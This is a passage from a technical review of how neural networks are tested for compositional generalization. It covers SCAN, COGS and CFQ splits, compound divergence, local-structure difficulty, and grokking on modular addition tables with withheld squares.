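None of this was visible on a random split, where the networks scored 100% whichever scaling they used. In Wu and colleagues' breakdown of the 81%, the score was 95% on the lexical tests and 0% on every structural test, so the better training had fixed only the lexical failures.

Csordás and colleagues also separated two difficulties in SCAN's length split. Transformers usually receive absolute position codes, which mark a word as, for example, the seventh in the sequence, so positions beyond the training lengths are new to the network. Relative codes instead mark how far apart two words are. With training commands of up to 26 actions, a transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer scored 21% with absolute codes and 100% with relative codes.

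At the original limit of 22 actions, the same network scored 20%. Under this lower limit, some combinations of words never appear in training, and 80% of the test commands contain one of them. A network that handled every new length but none of the new combinations would score about 20%, so most of the remaining failures were probably failures to combine words.

These results make model selection difficult, because accuracy on a random split is no guide to generalization, and choosing settings by their score on the withheld test tunes the network to that test. Csordás and colleagues had to examine the generalization test to diagnose the stopping problem. They recommend a separate validation set that also requires generalization, and a harder final test, for instance one with longer sequences. They also advise choosing by accuracy instead of loss (the error measure that training minimizes),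 because the two rose together on some of these tests.

### Words that pretrained networks have already met

Withholding a word from the training set is ineffective if the network was trained on that word elsewhere. T5's pretraining data almost certainly contains sentences with "hedgehog" as an object, so T5's COGS score may partly reflect those. T5 scored 83% overall on the original test. It scored between 64% and 69% when invented strings such as "bahufowu" replaced the withheld words, and between 6% and 32%, depending on the entries' starting values, when new vocabulary entries replaced them.

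Unfamiliar strings are also harder to process, so these drops do not measure the effect of prior exposure alone. A useful control tests each new word in new sentences but in the same grammatical role as in training. With invented strings, T5 scored 70% to 78% on this control and 74% to 80% on the lexical generalisation tests, so it had no extra difficulty with the new roles. With new vocabulary entries that started from random values, it scored 79% on the control but only 37% on the lexical tests, which is much better evidence of a failure to generalise.

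In the same setup, a smaller T5 scored 28% overall after full pretraining and 75% without any. Pretraining can evidently make a network worse at using a truly new word while improving its score on the published test.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, found a similar pattern when they put invented words into SCAN's "turn left" split and a set of geography questions. Scores fell sharply for pretrained networks but not for networks trained from scratch.

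Prior exposure to the withheld words does not explain all the benefits of pretraining, though. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining only on non-English text, or even only on program code, also improved generalization on SCAN and COGS. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made it worse.

### Failures that came from the output format

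A network can also fail COGS because of how the answers are written. Wu and colleagues changed the format of the logical forms without changing their meaning. In the original data, every variable begins with the symbols "x" and "_", which carry no information. Deleting them raised a transformer's accuracy from 74.4% to 91.9% on one of the harder lexical tests, in which names that were subjects in training appear as objects. They suggest that the network had learned to expect "x" after a comma, because "x" followed commas far more often than any name did.

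The nesting tests mix depth with length, because deeper sentences are also longer. Their answers contain position numbers that never occurred in training, so the network has no trained representation for them. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which added long sequences and high position numbers without any deeper nesting. Transformers and LSTMs trained on these examples both did far better on the nesting tests, surpassing every earlier published result.

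Kim and Linzen had considered a similar explanation and found that only 0.5% of the nesting errors had the right structure with wrong numbers. In 90.3% of the errors, the network stopped too early. These early stops still fit Wu and colleagues' account, because a network that has never produced long answers may stop too early whatever the structure.

Their results on subject descriptions are harder to interpret. Both networks initially scored 0%. Moving some described objects to the front of the sentence, and adding filler words ("um") to shift the position numbers, raised the transformer's score to 20.5% and the LSTM's to 8.7%. Adding sentences with another kind of description, such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", raised the scores to 82.7% and 88.7%, respectively, when the logical form used the same label for both kinds.

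Wu and colleagues attribute the earlier failures mostly to the numbering of variables. But the added sentences also supply part of the evidence that the original training set lacked, by showing that a subject can have a description at all. The jump to over 80% may owe as much to this evidence as to the numbering.

The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, drops the redundant symbols, assigns variable numbers at random, adds longer examples and accepts any answer with the right meaning. These changes did not make every test easier. Networks did worse on several tests once the numbers no longer followed word order, which suggests that the old numbering had sometimes helped them. On subject descriptions, LSTMs averaged 13.4% and transformers 4.5%.

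### Disagreement between benchmarks

If these splits all measured one ability to combine familiar parts, networks should rank in roughly the same order on each. Sun and colleagues tested this with six kinds of network on 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS and two collections of human-written questions. For each pair of splits, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the networks rank in the same order on both and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

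The correlation between pairs of splits averaged 0.22. Repeated runs on the same split, differing only in the random seed, had an average correlation of 0.76, so chance variation explains only part of the disagreement between splits. Just 10 of the 153 pairs reached 0.7, and many of the highest correlations were between a random split and a structured one.

Rankings of the networks did not agree much better when the splits were of the same kind. Correlations between length splits averaged only 0.16 across the four datasets, and the correlation between SCAN's length split and one for COGS was 0.01. With only six networks, each correlation is a rough estimate, but it is clear enough that a good result on one of these splits is weak evidence of which network will do best on another.

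Individual scores can be just as inconsistent. T5 scored 95.0% on SCAN's "jump" split, while BART, another pretrained transformer, scored 0.4%. Both had presumably read "jump" many times, so prior exposure to a word does not guarantee a high score.

### Training on the skill itself

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead of the test. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a transformer on a series of small tasks that each require it to combine parts. For SCAN and COGS, they shuffled meanings among words of the same type from task to task, so "jump" might mean WALK in one task and LOOK in the next. The network had to infer the current meanings from a few examples given with each task.

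It scored at least 99.78% on three SCAN splits, including "jump" and "around right", and about 99.1% on the lexical COGS tests. It scored 0% on SCAN's length split and on the three structural COGS types.

Shuffling makes the verbs trade meanings thousands of times during training, which gives the network ample evidence that they all combine in the same way. The original "jump" split lacked this evidence. The result therefore shows that an ordinary transformer can apply this principle to a new word once its training demonstrates it, but it is little evidence that a network would discover the principle from the original SCAN data. The shuffling does not demonstrate longer or deeper structures, which may be why scores on those tests did not improve.

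### Where scores stand

Standard networks now do well on most of the lexical tests and badly on the structural ones. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites results of around 90% on lexical COGS and almost 0% on structural COGS. In a version of COGS without variables, the figures are above 95% and about 10%. That version is easier partly because it loses some of the meaning. Wu and colleagues point out that its formula for "A zebra needs to walk" would also describe one zebra that needs another to walk.

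Specialised systems do better on some tests. One transformer variant in Wu and colleagues' comparison reached 25% and 35% on the two nesting tests, but its developers had tuned it on samples from the generalization tests. Some systems with built-in symbolic components solve SCAN completely. However, Csordás and colleagues note that methods designed for SCAN have brought only limited gains on other datasets.

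Larger models have not closed the gap either. Kim and Linzen found that a transformer with five times as many parameters did no better. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) compared T5 networks of up to 11 billion parameters. The largest scored 98.3% on SCAN's "jump" split but only 2.0% on the length split, where the much smaller base version scored 14.4%. Orhan found that larger networks generalised worse when trained from scratch on these small datasets, but gained more from pretraining.

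The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these networks, so the scores do not show what they can do. Running the published tests on them would not reliably measure their abilities either, because their training data covers much of the internet and probably includes the SCAN and COGS files. A fair test would need at least newly invented words and newly generated sentences.

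## CFQ: splits chosen by compound divergence

SCAN and COGS withhold words, lengths and structures that were chosen by hand. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a search algorithm to look for a test set that contains the same basic elements as the training set, in the same proportions, but combines them as differently as possible.

The CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions) dataset was built for splits chosen by compound divergence. It contains 239,357 generated English questions, mostly about films, such as "Did Dianna Rhodes's spouse produce Soldier Blue?" The network has to translate each question into SPARQL, a database query language, so that the answer can be looked up in Freebase, a database of facts.

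### Atoms and compounds in one question

The generator builds each question and its query by applying rules from a list of 443, and it records the rules it applied and how they depended on each other. For "Who directed M0?", where M0 stands for a film's name, one rule supplies "who", another supplies "directed", another attaches an object to a verb, and another joins "who" to the verb phrase. Further rules turn the result into a query for every person who directed M0.

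Each rule is an atom. A compound is a group of linked rule applications, such as the rule for "directed" together with the rule that gives it an object. "Who edited M0?" would share most of this question's atoms but none of the compounds that involve "directed".

Small compounds often occur inside larger ones, so counting them all equally would count the same combination several times. Keysers and colleagues therefore give each compound a weight. For example, if 60% of a compound's occurrences lie inside the same larger compound, its weight is 0.4.

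### Measuring the difference between two sets

Let $p_k$ be the share of the $k$-th atom or compound in the training set, and $q_k$ its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient measures how similar the two distributions are:

$$C_\alpha(P\|Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The divergence is one minus this coefficient. Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

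The reason for the two values is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose there are only two compounds, x and y, and each makes up half of the test set:

| Share of y in training | Divergence with α = 0.5 | Divergence with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 0% | 0.29 | 0.46 |

With $\alpha = 0.5$, making y rare produces most of the divergence, and removing y altogether adds little. This suits atoms, whose proportions should match. With $\alpha = 0.1$, most of the divergence comes from y being absent, which suits compounds because the main concern is whether a combination appears in training at all.

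### Searching for the split

The algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to them in turn. At each step, it picks the example that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets. It also sometimes removes examples, so that early choices don't commit it to a poor split. It chooses the first example and makes some later choices at random, so repeated runs give different splits.

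The search for a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split maximizes compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Keysers and colleagues made three such splits of CFQ, each with about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. Their compound divergences were between 0.69 and 0.71. Putting the questions with the longest queries in the test set gave only 0.18, and withholding whole query patterns gave 0.01. On SCAN, the search reached about 0.74, compared with 0.44 for a length split.

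Keysers and colleagues tested three kinds of network, including the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. To avoid tuning the networks to the test, they chose the training settings on a random split. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
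| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

Across CFQ splits that included intermediate compound divergences, accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. Divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while differences in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%.

Splits with nearly the same compound divergence can still differ a lot in difficulty. The divergences of the three MCD splits differ by less than 0.02, but the networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first split and must have averaged around 10% on the other two, since their averages over all three were between 15% and 19%.

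The most common error was to leave out part of the query. Sometimes the networks connected the parts wrongly. Given "What sibling of M0 was M1's parent?", one network produced a query that meant "What sibling of M0 was a sibling of M1's parent?" The training set contained "sibling of" followed by a name 2,331 times, and a name followed by "'s parent" 1,222 times, but never "What sibling". Keysers and colleagues argue that the phrases it did contain were enough to answer correctly.

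Keysers and colleagues' argument is plausible because they designed every rule to work the same way wherever it applies. If the candidate rules all have this property, thousands of examples of each phrase should be enough to establish what it contributes to a query. The low scores are then fairly good evidence that the networks had not learned the generator's rules. But the researchers checked only a few questions by hand to see whether the examples were enough, and the search algorithm does not check the rest.

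### A perfect score with an undetermined answer

Suppose there are four atoms, a, b, c and d. The training set consists of the pairs ac and bd, and the test set of ad and bc. Each atom makes up a quarter of both sets, so the coefficient for atoms is $4 \times 0.25^{0.5} \times 0.25^{0.5} = 1$ and the atom divergence is 0, the best possible value. No pair occurs in both sets, so every term in the sum for compounds is zero and the compound divergence is 1, also the best possible value.

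Now suppose that the training answers are 13 for ac and 24 for bd. At least three rules fit them:

- Rule A: the first letter gives the first digit (a = 1, b = 2) and the second letter gives the second digit (c = 3, d = 4).
- Rule B: the first letter gives the second digit (a = 3, b = 4) and the second letter gives the first digit (c = 1, d = 2).
- Rule C: the first letter gives both digits (a = 13, b = 24) and the second letter has no effect.

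| Pair | Set | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | training | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| bd | training | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ad | test | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| bc | test | 23 | 14 | 24 |

The three rules give different answers on both test pairs. A and B both build the answer from a separate contribution by each letter, so requiring the learner to be compositional does not decide between them. Adding a training example in which a alone gives 1 would leave A as the only rule that fits the training data.

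In Keysers and colleagues' introductory example, the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test swaps the verbs to ask "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" From only those two training questions, a learner could not tell which part of the first query comes from "directed" and which from "who". The full dataset is far less ambiguous because its atoms appear in many different questions. The divergence formula does not measure ambiguity, since it uses only the frequencies of atoms and compounds, so a designer has to check separately that the training data determine the answers.

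### Splits of questions written by people

Keysers and colleagues could list the compounds in each question because their generator had recorded its steps. Questions written by people have no such record. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020), Shaw, Chang and colleagues therefore took atoms and compounds only from the target, the formal query the network must produce. In a dataset of geography questions, for example, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound. They call the result a target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) split.

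Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Split the examples at random.
2. Swap examples between the two sets until every atom occurs at least once in training.
3. Keep swapping pairs of examples that raise the compound divergence without breaking that condition, and stop when no such pair can be found.

The second step is much looser than requiring an atom divergence of 0.02. An atom could be common in the test set but appear only once in training, so a network might fail because it had too little training on the atom, not because the combination is new. The measure also doesn't account for the wording of the questions.

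*Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applies compound divergence beyond text, to a split of annotated kitchen videos in which the atoms are verbs and nouns. The SCAN version also remains in use. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses it to test a way of generating extra training data, and *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) uses it to test training methods.

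### Small missing structures

A single divergence for the whole split cannot show which test questions will be hard. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, looked at individual questions. They trained two sizes each of T5 and BART on many splits of five datasets. In every split, no test program (the formal expression the network must produce) appeared in training. The four networks all succeeded or all failed on 75% to 87% of the questions, far more often than expected by chance given their average scores. Difficulty therefore seemed to depend mostly on the question and the training set.

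Bogin and colleagues propose that a question is hard if its program contains a local structure that neither appears in the training set nor resembles one that does. A program is a tree in which a function such as `or` is the parent of its arguments. A local structure is a connected piece of that tree with two to four symbols, such as `or` with `exists` directly beneath it.

Two structures count as similar if they have the same shape and differ in one symbol, and the two differing symbols occur in similar surroundings. In one of the paper's examples, `exists` and `most` appear under the same parents (100% overlap) and share one of two kinds of child (50% overlap), so their similarity is the average, 75%. To predict how easy a question is, the rule finds the most similar training structure for each structure in the question's program, then takes the lowest of these similarities.

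With the best structure size for each dataset, the rule rated a question the networks solved as easier than one they failed between 78% and 93% of the time. Program length did no better than chance. The networks' mistakes also tended to occur where the rule would predict. In COVR, a dataset of generated questions about animals in pictures, 76.5% of the failures on programs with an unseen pair of symbols began exactly where the network had to complete such a pair. In the other datasets, the figure was between 28% and 45%.

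To compare their rule with divergence, Bogin and colleagues averaged its predictions over each split and correlated them with accuracy:

| Predictor | COVR (124 splits) | Overnight (50 splits) |
|---|---|---|
| Local structures | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Compound divergence (TMCD) | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The ranges cover the three structure sizes. Overnight is a set of questions on several everyday subjects. Based on the squared correlations, divergence accounts for 13% and 36% of the variation in accuracy, well below the 81% to 88% that Keysers and colleagues found. Keysers and colleagues made their splits with one algorithm that deliberately varied the divergence, while Bogin and colleagues withheld program templates or pairs of grammar rules. Divergence seems to predict difficulty well when splits are made to differ in divergence, and much less well otherwise.

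Bogin and colleagues then used their rule to build splits. They picked a parent-child pair and moved every program containing it or a similar pair into the test set. In a control, they withheld only half of the similar pairs.

| What training lacks | COVR | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Random program templates | 94.6% | 54.2% |
| A group of similar pairs | 19.7% | 8.4% |
| Half of such a group | 92.6% | 38.6% |

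The control suggests that the networks can usually produce an unseen pair in COVR if training contains a similar one, and usually fail if it does not. Interpolation would produce this pattern, with similarity measured by shared surroundings. A network that had learned a general rule for `or` should not need a similar pair. However, results vary a lot around the averages, and the 19.7% comes from only four splits. The similarity rule also doesn't account for how people phrase their questions, and it worked less well on questions written by people.

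### When higher divergence goes with higher accuracy

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* reports that accuracy rose with compound divergence, the opposite of the relation in CFQ. It used 120 variants of SCAN that kept the test set fixed and added up to 90 invented verbs or new sentence structures to the training set. Accuracy rose from 0–3% to 60–90%, and its correlations with compound divergence were between 0.89 and 0.96.

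The formula shows why both can rise. Suppose the test set contains only one compound, which makes up half of the training set. If new training material reduces that share to 5%, the divergence rises from 0.07 to 0.26, even though the compound is still in the training set. Meanwhile, the extra verbs give the network more evidence that all verbs combine in the same way. The paper concludes that compound divergence is "too vague" to serve as a general measure.

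These experiments show that a compound divergence cannot be interpreted without knowing whether it comes from a harder test set or a more varied training set. They do not show that the procedure of Keysers and colleagues fails when followed exactly, because atom divergence also rose, and the procedure would have kept it below 0.02.

Consistent with this, *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) proves an upper limit on how much the error of a robot following a sequence of instructions can change between training and test. The limit depends on the size of the shifts in the frequencies of a single subtask, in the combinations around it, and in the situations and actions that go with each instruction. Small shifts therefore guarantee a small change in error, but the error may also change little when the shifts are large.

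### Interpolation at maximum divergence

High compound divergence makes interpolation less likely to succeed, but does not rule it out. If the generator in the a, b, c, d example used rule C, each new combination would have the same answer as the training pair with the same first letter, so a model that copied that answer would score 100% even at a compound divergence of 1.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found this problem in tests where a network must apply a sequence of operations to a string of letters. Their six operations included sorting the letters, extracting the vowels and finding the most frequent letter. Different sequences can have the same effect. For instance, if the most frequent letter is a vowel, extracting the vowels before or after finding it gives the same result. A network can then solve an unseen sequence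 by treating it as an equivalent one it has already learned.

One experiment measured how much it helps to have equivalents of the test sequences in training. It grouped sequences of six operations that gave the same output on at least 1% of random strings. Small transformers trained to give only the final output scored 4% when whole groups were left out of training, and 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent from its group in training. In both cases, none of the test sequences themselves appeared in training.

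The result depends on detecting partial equivalences as well as exact ones. When Pruthi and colleagues grouped only sequences that agreed on at least 95% of strings, the networks scored 84% on supposedly unfamiliar groups, because many partially equivalent sequences remained in training. They recommend counting a combination as unseen only if no training combination produces the same mapping from inputs to outputs.

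CFQ has not had an equivalent check. Keysers and colleagues tested three neural networks on it but no interpolation baseline. The networks' low scores suggest that relying on similarity to training questions seldom produces the right query, but only such a baseline could confirm this. Even in an MCD split, some compounds occur in both the training and test sets, so a network could answer some test questions by substituting one familiar phrase for another.

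## Addition tables with a square removed

The distance between a new question and the training questions is hard to measure in CFQ but easier to measure in addition, where every problem is a cell in a table. A researcher can remove part of the table and measure how far each missing cell is from the nearest remaining one. Addition is also the task behind one of the best-supported claims that a small network has learned the process that produced its data.

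In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for several operations, most of them modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 96 + 1 gives 0. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes between 4 and 6. The networks were trained on a random share of each table and tested on the rest. For many operations they eventually completed the table perfectly, sometimes long after fitting the training data. With half of the division table, a network fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to do as well on the test. Power and colleagues call this late improvement "grokking".

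### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 after training on 30% of the table. They found that it adds numbers as angles. On a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks, numbered from 0, mark 50 lies at 159.3° and mark 70 at 223.0°. Their sum is 382.3°, a full turn plus 22.3°, which is the position of mark 7, the correct answer because 120 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 7.

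The network does this with sines and cosines. It first converts a and b separately into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and k is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. Its middle layers then combine them:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The output layer scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest, at 1, when c is correct. With k = 1, the numbers on either side of the correct answer score 0.998, so one circle barely separates them from it. The network adds the scores from five values of k, which separates the answers better because a wrong answer that scores high on one circle usually scores low on another.

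Deleting these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting the others slightly improved it. This intervention is much stronger evidence than the test score, because even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a network uses this algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms for the same task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) later extended the account to multiplication, describing a transformer that uses logarithms to convert the problem to addition.

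### What a random split leaves open

Copying the most similar example worked well in Connect-4, but it fails on a modular addition table. Two different problems that share a number in the same position always have different answers, because changing only b changes a + b. A method that copies answers from such matches would score 0% even on a random split.

Because a + b equals b + a, a network trained on 17 + 40 can use it to answer 40 + 17 in the test set. On a random split, the share of test problems that leak this way roughly equals the share of the table used for training. That share was about 30% for Nanda and colleagues and about 60% for Freeborn, who used the same table and describes the result as an internalised model of modular addition.

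In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) checked for leakage from mirrored pairs by also scoring the test pairs whose mirror images were missing from training. They trained ten one-block transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 113, and all ten ended with at least 99.9% accuracy on the rest. Leakage cannot explain this result, since about four in five test pairs had no mirror image in training.

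Mirror pairs (a + b and b + a) seem to make the task easier. When *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) kept only one of each pair in a table modulo 53 and trained on half of what remained, test accuracy peaked at 85%. Training on 80% restored generalisation, so part of the problem was having less data. Networks also do not use the symmetry from the start. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that a network's answers to a + b and b + a did not agree, even on training problems, until it grokked.

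Ordinary addition leaks much more, because the same digits recur across problems. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) tested a simple program that stores the column sums it has seen, such as "7 plus 8 with no carry gives 5, carry 1", and uses them to solve new two-digit problems. Only 200 column sums are possible, and the program scored 100% on a random split. On four splits that withheld particular digit pairs, carries or orderings, it scored between 0% and 9%. Letting it reverse the digits raised two of the 0% scores to 85% and 70%. A baseline like this takes little compute and shows which splits a table of column sums can solve.

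### The withheld square

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, withheld a solid block of problems. They call a network's reasoning "case-based" if removing similar examples from training makes it fail, and "rule-based" if it does not. (Researchers have since applied the first label to video models too.) Their five tasks were:

- ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99
- addition modulo 113
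- addition in base 9, where 8 + 1 is written 10
- the formula a + 2b + 3
- a word problem that gives the numbers of heads and legs on a farm and asks how many rabbits and chickens there are

For ordinary addition, they withheld the 441 of 10,000 problems in which both numbers were between 40 and 60. Every number still appeared in training with many partners. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on the remaining problems.

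On a random split, GPT-2 reached 100% accuracy on every task after training on 70% of the data. With the square removed, it trained on more than 95% of the data but failed on a region in the middle of the square, though it still did well near the edges. Hu and colleagues call this region a "hole" and conclude that the network relied on nearby cases.

The hole appeared wherever the squares were, and also in a larger, 500 by 500 table with a proportionally larger square. Repeating the rarer numbers in training, so that all numbers were equally common, did not remove it. GPT-2 was right on the whole square when the sides were 10 long, but did steadily worse as they grew to 20, 30 and 40. A version with three times as many parameters did better on the larger squares but still left holes.

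Results for larger models vary more. Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch on base-9 addition, scored 30.2% inside the square and 92% on a random split. When Hu and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama, they found no obvious hole. They suspected that pretraining had included similar problems, so they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, and a hole appeared. GPT-3.5, also pretrained, scored 97.5% on a larger square in base 9, against 99.98% on a random split. Hu and colleagues count this as a hole too, but a network that gets 97.5% of a large withheld region right clearly does not depend on close neighbours for most of it.

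### Nearby in what sense?

Removing a square of problems can also remove a digit-level step from training. Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out its working digit by digit, in a "scratchpad". This raised its accuracy on the larger squares, and the regions where it failed became triangles. The network failed on 47 + 48 but not on 42 + 43, although both were well inside the square. Adding 47 + 48 requires the column sum 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens place, which occurs only when both numbers are in the forties and their units produce a carry. All those problems were in the withheld square. Adding 42 + 43 requires only 4 + 4, which had often appeared in the units column during training.

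Shintani's program would behave this way if those entries were missing from its table. Hu and colleagues take the behaviour as further evidence against rule-based reasoning, but their own definition allows a rule-based network to memorise basic facts if there are finitely many and a reasonable training set can cover them. Column addition has 200 such facts, and this training set left some out. The triangles show that the network had not learned that a carry always adds one. However, a network that combines memorised column sums is much closer to following a rule than one that recalls whole problems.

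Something similar may have happened with Llama in base 9. In one experiment with numbers of up to three digits, it correctly answered 400 + 388 = 788 but gave 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400. Hu and colleagues suggest that Llama was misled by the closeness of 388 and 400, which differ by only 1 in base 9. But the withheld square contained every problem in which both numbers begin with 4, so 4 + 4 never appeared in the leftmost column during training. Although 400 + 388 was also in the square, all its column sums had appeared in training, including 4 + 3 in the leftmost column. Hu and colleagues also report that Llama's errors usually came when both numbers began with 4, which fits the lack of training on 4 + 4 better than it fits numerical closeness.

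### Giving the network the rule

Hu and colleagues then tried to produce rule-based behaviour directly. Their method, rule-following fine-tuning, gives the network a short program for column addition with each training problem and teaches it to quote each line, carry it out and write down the new values of the variables. They trained on numbers of one to five digits and tested on longer ones. Llama-2-7B scored 91.1% on nine-digit sums, while the scratchpad version scored under 40%. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to exceed 95% on 12-digit sums.

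These scores measure something different from the square test because the researchers supplied the rule. Success shows that the networks can carry out a procedure, not that they can discover one from examples. The networks also write out their working, so they can read back intermediate results instead of holding them in their activations. Removing the line-by-line quotation of the program hurt performance most. Removing the program from the input made little difference as long as the network still quoted it.

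The remaining errors were mostly slips in basic operations, such as deleting two items from a list instead of one. Hu and colleagues report that the networks always chose the right line to execute. A score below 100% on long sums is therefore weak evidence that a network has not learned the rule.

### What else could fill the hole

The training data determine the answers inside the square under a modest assumption: that each answer is some quantity depending only on a, plus another depending only on b. Three distant training problems then settle 50 + 50:

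$$(50 + 10) + (10 + 50) - (10 + 10) = 60 + 60 - 20 = 100$$

The same calculation gives 112 for 56 + 56 modulo 113.

The square does less well on the requirement that interpolation give wrong answers. Here are the results of several simple methods at the centre of the square in two of the tasks:

| Method | 50 + 50 | 56 + 56 modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | 112 |
| Copy the nearest training problem in the same row or column | 89 or 111 | 101 or 10 |
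| Average the training answers on opposite sides of the square | 100 | 55.5 |
| Fit a flat plane to all training answers | 100 | about 56 |
| Take the midpoint round the circle of 113 numbers | does not apply | 112 |

For ordinary addition, the nearest problems to 50 + 50 outside the square, in the same row or column, include 39 + 50 and 61 + 50. Copying either answer fails, but averaging 89 and 111 gives exactly 100. A fitted plane also gets every problem in the square right, because a + b is a plane, as is the formula a + 2b + 3. Passing the square test on these tasks would therefore rule out copying but would not show that the network had learned a rule.

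GPT-2 failed this test, and more badly than the label "case-based" suggests. At the centre of the removed square, it did worse than a plane with three adjustable parameters. It had learned neither the addition rule nor a smooth trend that would have given the same answers.

The modular square is a better test because the answers wrap round from 112 to 0 in the middle of it. For example, 56 + 56 is 112, but 57 + 56 is 0. The neighbours outside the square, 45 + 56 and 67 + 56, have the answers 101 and 10, which average 55.5, far from 112. Fitting a plane does no better. In the full table, every row contains each number from 0 to 112 once, so every row averages 56 and the best-fitting plane is flat, and removing the square barely tilts it.

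But a method could treat the answers as points on a circle. Counting up from 101 to 10 then takes 22 steps, through 112 and 0, and the halfway point is 112. This is still interpolation, with a similarity measure that suits the task. A pass on the modular square therefore rules out averaging along a straight line but not averaging around a circle.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FANformer*, modified the transformer so that its attention layers compute sines and cosines of learned combinations of their inputs. They took this network and a standard transformer, each with about a billion parameters and pretrained on text, and fine-tuned both on the modular addition table and on a table of a + 2b + 3, with squares removed. Both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. The standard transformer's accuracy fell to nearly zero in the middle of the squares, while the modified network's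 accuracy showed no obvious drop there in either task.

Dong and colleagues conclude that their network has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. Their result on a + 2b + 3 is weak evidence for this, because a model that only fits a plane would also pass. Their result on modular addition is stronger evidence, but they had built in the functions that make it easy to interpolate around a circle. This result shows that a suitable architecture can fill in the removed square, but not whether the network computes a general sum there.

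### The algorithm and the holes

The general algorithm for modular addition that Nanda and colleagues reported converts a and b to angles separately. Every number in the removed square appeared in training with other partners, so a network that carried out the algorithm exactly would also add the pairs in the square correctly. Errors there suggest that the trained network did not carry it out exactly.

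GPT-2 may have learned something else because it was a pretrained language model and was trained for only 100 passes through the data. Hu and colleagues therefore repeated the test in a setting known to produce grokking, with a small one-layer transformer, addition modulo 59 and 20,000 passes. Such a network reaches 100% test accuracy when trained on a random 80% of the table. They removed a 16-by-16 square, which left 92% of the table for training, and trained five networks. Test accuracy rose after the networks had fitted the training data, but it stayed well below training accuracy, and holes remained.

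The numbers in this experiment are again arbitrary symbols, so the network cannot treat numerical neighbours as close until training has given it some arrangement of the symbols. Multiplying every number by 2, modulo 59, rearranges the symbols without changing how they add. For an untrained network, removing a square of consecutive numbers is therefore the same problem as removing a block of numbers spaced two apart. In both cases, the network is missing every combination of one group of symbols with another from the start of training.

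Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different networks. Removing the square means training a new network, so the result is not direct evidence about a network trained on a random split. The network trained on a random split could use the trigonometric algorithm for every problem and still have needed examples from all over the table to learn it. Both findings can be true because "case-based", as Hu and colleagues define it, describes how what training produces depends on the data, while the algorithm describes how one trained network computes.

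Memorised answers can also mask the algorithm, as Millière and Rathkopf noted. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that a transformer's output, when reduced to its eight strongest frequencies, reached 50% accuracy on withheld pairs about 700 training updates before the full output did. They also prove that training can remove such interference on a structured split, where the training set contains just under half the table and the test set includes whole diagonals. Test accuracy rises from 0% to 100% as the interfering terms shrink. But the proof starts from constructed weights that already contain the arithmetic, so it does not show that ordinary training would find that arithmetic.

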